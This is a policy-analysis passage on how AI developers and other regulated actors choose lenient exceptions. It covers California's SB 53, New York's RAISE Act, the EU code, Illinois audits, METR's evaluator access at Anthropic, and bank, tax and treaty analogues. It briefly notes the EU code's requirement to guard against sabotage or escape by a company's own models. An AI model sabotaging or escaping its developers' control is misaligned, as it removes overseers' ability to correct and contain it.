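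For the same reason, outsiders should place less weight on the voluntary document. A company can publish an ambitious policy to win trust, knowing that it can miss the targets without violating its legally binding framework.

A third reason is flexibility. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect the company's changing practices. Under SB 53, though, a company can change its binding framework at any time and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. A legal document may still be slower to change in practice. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material updates go before a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary.

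Gallagher reports Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. If legislators left the content open for that reason, a company that writes a general framework is using a freedom they intended.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for rules that would apply to its own business, including a power for governments to block dangerous releases. This also complicates the view that Anthropic wants as little binding law as possible. A company can consistently support strict rules for the whole industry while avoiding strict rules that bind only itself, which is the collective action argument Anthropic used to justify dropping the pause.

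There is good evidence that OpenAI's binding document commits it to less than its voluntary one, since the two differ in the safeguards they require. The evidence for Anthropic is fairly good, although its binding document covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary one. The choice looks like exemption shopping to the extent that each company had already written suitable promises and left them out of the document that carries a penalty. Their motives are less clear, because a cautious lawyer would advise leaving those promises out even if the company fully intended to keep them.

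SB 53 also restricts what companies can say in their voluntary documents. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule also covers statements outside the legal framework, so a company could face a penalty for claiming in a voluntary policy to have a safeguard it knew it lacked. A sincere promise that the company later broke would be harder to treat as a false statement.

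### What New York and the EU change

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Delaney and colleagues describe the text of the two laws as substantially identical and say that neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company can therefore use one general document in both states. The New York law adds a possible penalty for failing to follow that document but gives the company no reason to make stricter promises in it.

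The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more effect on what safety documents contain. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code must base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. A framework that never addresses when to stop can't satisfy the code. The code also defines "use" to include the company's own use, and signatories must guard against sabotage or escape by their models. The code applies only to signatories, but other companies must still show that they comply with the AI Act.

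OpenAI's rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk closely follows the code's approach. Because OpenAI put the rule in the document it uses for SB 53, California can enforce a promise that OpenAI may have written mainly for Europe. Using one document for several laws can therefore make the binding text stricter than the most lenient of those laws requires.

Legal deadlines have also prompted companies to write more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. It also describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

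The public text may also understate OpenAI's obligations to European regulators. Under the EU code, the Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework. The full version may contain more specific safeguards, which the European AI Office could check but a reader in California could not.

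## Rule designs that limit exemption shopping

To stop exemption shopping, a legislator has to make an exception harder to claim for people it doesn't fit, without making it too hard for everyone else. Each remedy changes one or two terms of the cost model.

### One gate for all exceptions

A single office could receive every request under a rule and decide which exception, if any, fits. An applicant's choice of exception would then be more likely to be overruled, and the ruling would come before the system is in use. This also delays every applicant, including those with an obvious case.

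US bank regulators use part of this design. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and CSBS's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), a bank that wants to switch between state and national charters must send its application to both its current federal regulator and its prospective one. The bank can still choose between regulators, but both know about the proposed switch before either decides.

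Illinois has tried to make the routes to compliance more alike. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets an AI developer comply by following a federal rule the state has designated as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits. A developer that switches to the federal route therefore still has to undergo audits, the most burdensome duty.

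Requiring an office to approve exemptions fails if the office grants them too freely, as the FDA did with antibody tests in March 2020 before reversing itself seven weeks later. It also doesn't stop an actor who privately decides that the rule doesn't apply and never asks the office.

### A ban on switching after a refusal

Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking reform, bars a bank from switching between state and federal charters while it is under a formal enforcement order or has an agreement with its supervisor about a significant problem. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*, says the section is meant to limit "charter shopping" by banks that want to escape tough supervision. In the cost formula, the ban makes a troubled bank's second application almost certain to fail.

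The ban has an exception, which applies if the new regulator sends the old one a plan for dealing with the problem and agrees to carry it out, and the old regulator does not object within 30 days. In 2012 the agencies expected such exceptions to be rare and generally limited to cases where a bank had already dealt with most of the problem or its circumstances had changed substantially, for instance through new owners or managers.

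United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank that serves foreign banks and digital-asset companies, used the exception in 2026. The Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking had put it under a cease-and-desist order in August 2024 over its anti-money-laundering controls. It applied for a national charter in November 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, approved the change on 15 May 2026 in *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026), on condition that the bank accept a new order with "substantively similar" provisions within three business days of converting. Neither Texas nor the Federal Reserve (2026) objected, although Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, saw no compelling argument for the conversion.

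The bank was still nominally under an enforcement order after it changed regulators. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a new consent order that requires better sanctions compliance, among other improvements. But Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the new order appears to drop the old one's separate requirements on corporate governance, including board members' qualifications. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its own order on 2 September.

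The bank may have had a good reason to want a national charter, since it was expanding its digital-asset business. But in its decision letter, the OCC listed the legal steps without claiming that the bank had fixed most of its problems, which was the usual ground for an exception. The case shows a weakness in the veto, because the old regulator is about to lose responsibility for the bank and may see little to gain from objecting.

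Warren says regulators have approved only a few such exceptions since 2010. That suggests the ban has some effect, though nobody can count the banks it discouraged from applying.

Section 612 also covers banks that try to switch regulators before an order is issued. The current regulator must tell the new one about any investigation likely to end in an order, and share what it has found.

Under a similar rule for AI, a federal agency that had been refused a waiver could not declare the next week that its system was not high-impact. Banning all further claims after a refusal would be too strict, because an honest applicant may learn from the refusal that another exception fits better. It would be enough to require the applicant to disclose the refusal and to let the official who issued it comment.

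### Public registers of every exception claimed

The dispute over United Texas Bank was possible because the regulators published their decisions. Barr's objection appeared the same day, and Warren could compare the two enforcement orders. A public register makes an exemption less attractive because others can see who claims it. It also makes the claim more likely to be overruled, since competitors, journalists and legislators can check it.

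Registers fail when they cover only some exceptions. If an agency must publish its waivers but can leave other fields blank, as happened in the US inventory of federal AI uses, it has a reason to avoid waivers. Entries also need enough detail to be checked. Illinois usefully requires a developer that removes information from a published safety document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

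Some information should stay out of a register. For example, a detailed account of why a company switched off a security control could help an attacker. Regulators can still record that the company used an exception while keeping the explanation confidential.

### Random audits of self-classification

Audits make it more likely that a claimed exemption will be overruled, while adding little to an honest user's burden. Tax authorities have tested audits on random samples of taxpayers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with about 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the Danish tax authority audited thoroughly. There was very little evasion on income that employers or banks had already reported, and much more on income that only the taxpayer reported. Taxpayers declared more of this self-reported income after an audit or a letter warning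 of one.

The difference between the two kinds of income suggests that an AI authority may need fewer audits where it has a record that the actor doesn't control. For example, if a provider calls its product preparatory, a customer's logs of how often staff follow the system's advice could serve as that record.

From 2028, Illinois requires every large AI developer to hire an independent auditor each year, rather than selecting developers at random. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

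That guarantees an audit, but not an adverse finding. The developer still writes the framework, and an auditor can do little to test a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the review to take place on its premises and can forbid copying or restrict notes. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the Act guarantees the Attorney General no more than the redacted version.

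The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't stop it from hiring a different firm after a critical report, so some developers may shop for auditors. Having a state agency assign auditors would remove that choice.

### Automatic expiry

When an exception expires, its users must file again each time they want to keep it, which by itself only adds paperwork. Expiry limits exemption shopping more when each renewal may be audited. If an authority checks 10% of renewals at random, a company that renews five times has a 41% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.9⁵).

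When time limits on exceptions fail, it is usually because the deadline is extended. The White House budget office said it would not renew the extensions it gave federal agencies in 2024, but a new administration then set a later deadline for all agencies. Abrupt expiry can also harm people who depend on a product. When an authority grants an exception, it could require a plan for withdrawing the system, so that it doesn't later have to choose between cutting off patients and extending the exception again.

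### General anti-avoidance rules

Legislators can't foresee every scheme, so many tax systems have a general rule against following the wording of the law to defeat its purpose. Britain's 2013 rule lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The authority must first get an opinion from an independent panel.

For its first three years the British rule had no penalty of its own, so a taxpayer who lost paid little more than the tax already due. Bown found the same weakness in trade law. In 2016 Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the tax at stake. If a scheme would save £100,000, a taxpayer who loses now pays £160,000. Ignoring fees and interest, the scheme is worth trying only if the chance of losing is below 62.5% (100 ÷ 160). The penalty helps, but a taxpayer with an even chance of winning would still try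 the scheme.

An AI law could let an authority apply the strict rule whenever a company had described or divided a system mainly to qualify for an exception, but that purpose would be hard to prove. The EU AI Act's fine for misclassifying a system to get round the rules already depends on purpose. A rule based on what the system does in use would be easier to enforce. Any general rule also creates uncertainty for honest companies, which may give up an exception they deserve. An independent panel can reduce that risk only as its opinions accumulate.

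### Decisions by someone other than the beneficiary

An outside decision-maker is more likely to overrule a claimed exemption because it doesn't share the savings from a lenient answer. AI companies have begun to admit outsiders, though mostly as observers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The six staff members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

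The first large test of these terms came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a question closely related to the one behind the company's threshold for automated research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

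A reader therefore knows how much is missing but can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions were a smaller problem in an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions.

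*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from law. The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The ban on vetoes addresses part of the criticism, and ending METR's access would now cause Anthropic some embarrassment. The criticism about authority still holds, because METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic about a threshold but can't require the company to apply the stricter safeguards.

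Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. Social ties are harder to regulate. Illinois addresses them only by requiring auditors to list their conflicts of interest in the report.

An independent decision-maker won't necessarily be strict. The Federal Reserve had no stake in United Texas Bank's savings and still let the bank go. An outside decision-maker also needs a reason to refuse, such as remaining responsible for what happens afterwards.

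### Why a rule may need its exceptions

These remedies could make exceptions so hard to use that a legislator might as well abolish them. The best argument against abolishing them is that if a strict requirement becomes unbearable in a situation nobody foresaw, those it binds will break it, repeal it or refuse to accept it in the first place. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause without ever using the competitor clause that would have relaxed it.

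Researchers on international treaties have studied this problem closely, because no government can be forced to sign a treaty or stay in one. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that promise each other low tariffs but can't predict how much pressure their own industries will later put on them. An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In the model, the clause makes governments more willing to sign the treaty and helps the treaty last longer.

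The result depends on how much the clause costs to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that protecting an industry is worth 2 to a government in a normal year and 30 in one very bad year, and that breaking the treaty would cost it 25 in lost trade. If the clause costs 1, the government uses it every year and the treaty achieves nothing. If the clause costs 40, the government breaks the treaty in the bad year, because protection is then worth more than the lost trade. If the clause costs between 2 and 25, the government uses it only in the bad year, pays the cost, and returns to low tariffs.

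Removing the clause has the same effect as setting the price at 40. Putting a price on exceptions therefore differs from having fewer of them, because an exception with a price still gives an actor in serious trouble a lawful way out while keeping everyone else from using it. In the model, the institution can't force a government to pay, so its main job is to confirm that the government has paid. Outside assessors could do the same for an AI company that invoked a competitor clause, by checking that it had made the promised disclosures and kept its safeguards above its rival's.

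Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested part of the theory in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*. They compared countries that had working antidumping laws, and so could use the main exception in world trade rules, with countries that did not. Countries with such laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Joining may itself lead a country to pass an antidumping law, so the researchers corrected for that effect, using a method that relies on statistical assumptions. The study shows that access to an exception is associated with deeper commitments, but it does not show how much a country should have to give up to use one.

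Governments appear to misuse antidumping more than any other exception, but a government that overuses it may still keep lower tariffs overall than it would have accepted without it. This possible benefit complicates the case for stopping exemption shopping, and counting misuse alone would miss it.

Mungan reaches a similar conclusion about domestic regulation. If low-risk firms can buy an exemption at the right price, the regulator can set the highest possible fine for all other firms without pushing low-risk ones into needless compliance. Violations may become rarer even though some firms have paid for permission to commit them.

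The treaty argument applies less well to an AI law than to a company's own framework. A company can lobby against a state's law or disobey it, but can't withdraw from it as a government can withdraw from a treaty. A single use of a trade exception raises prices for a while, whereas a dangerous model, once released, may do harm that no later payment can repair. In such cases, the rule may have to require some safeguards that an actor can't drop even when it uses an exception.

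### One law redesigned

The invented hospital law from the beginning has three exceptions: self-classification as "preparatory", a limited pilot, and emergency permission. A hospital wants to use its ranking system for emergency patients, and that use isn't preparatory. In invented units, the independent test costs the hospital 20, emergency permission 15 and the pilot 9. Falsely claiming that the system is preparatory costs 1 for the paperwork and carries a 5% chance of a penalty of 40, for an expected total of 3. Using the system without testing it or claiming an exception carries a 5% chance of a penalty of 160, for an expected cost of 8.

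| One change to the law | False "preparatory" claim | Use with no claim | Pilot | Hospital's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 9 | False claim |
| Ban on switching after a refusal | 3 | 8 | 9 | False claim |
| Claims expire every year | 3, each year | 8 | 9 | False claim |
| Public register, which adds 1 in publicity and doubles the chance of a check | 6 | 8 | 9 | False claim |
| Anti-avoidance rule that doubles the penalty for a false claim | 5 | 8 | 9 | False claim |
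| Ministry decides every claim in advance | Refused | 8 | 9 | Use with no claim |
| Random audit of 25% of claims | 11 | 8 | 9 | Use with no claim |
| Random audit of 25% of all hospitals | 11 | 40 | 9 | Pilot |

The ban on switching has no effect here because nobody has refused the hospital an exemption. The ministry's gate and the audit of claims both prevent the false claim, but they push the hospital to use the system without telling anyone. New York City made the same mistake when it reviewed only employers that had published audits of their hiring tools.

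Auditing a random sample of all hospitals limits exemption shopping the most. It makes both a false claim and silent use more costly than the pilot, while a hospital whose software really is preparatory still pays 1, as long as the inspectors are accurate. The audit rate has to be above 20%, because at 20% a false claim costs the same as the pilot.

Once the hospital is in the pilot, some of the weaker changes become useful, namely the six-month limit and a ban on relabelling the system as preparatory when the pilot ends.

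If the legislature also tried to make the law stricter by abolishing the pilot and the emergency permission, the hospital's only lawful option would be the full test, which costs 20. With 25% audits, a false claim would cost 11, so the hospital would go back to making one. To prevent that, the ministry would have to audit more than 47.5% of hospitals, over twice the rate it needs while the pilot exists.
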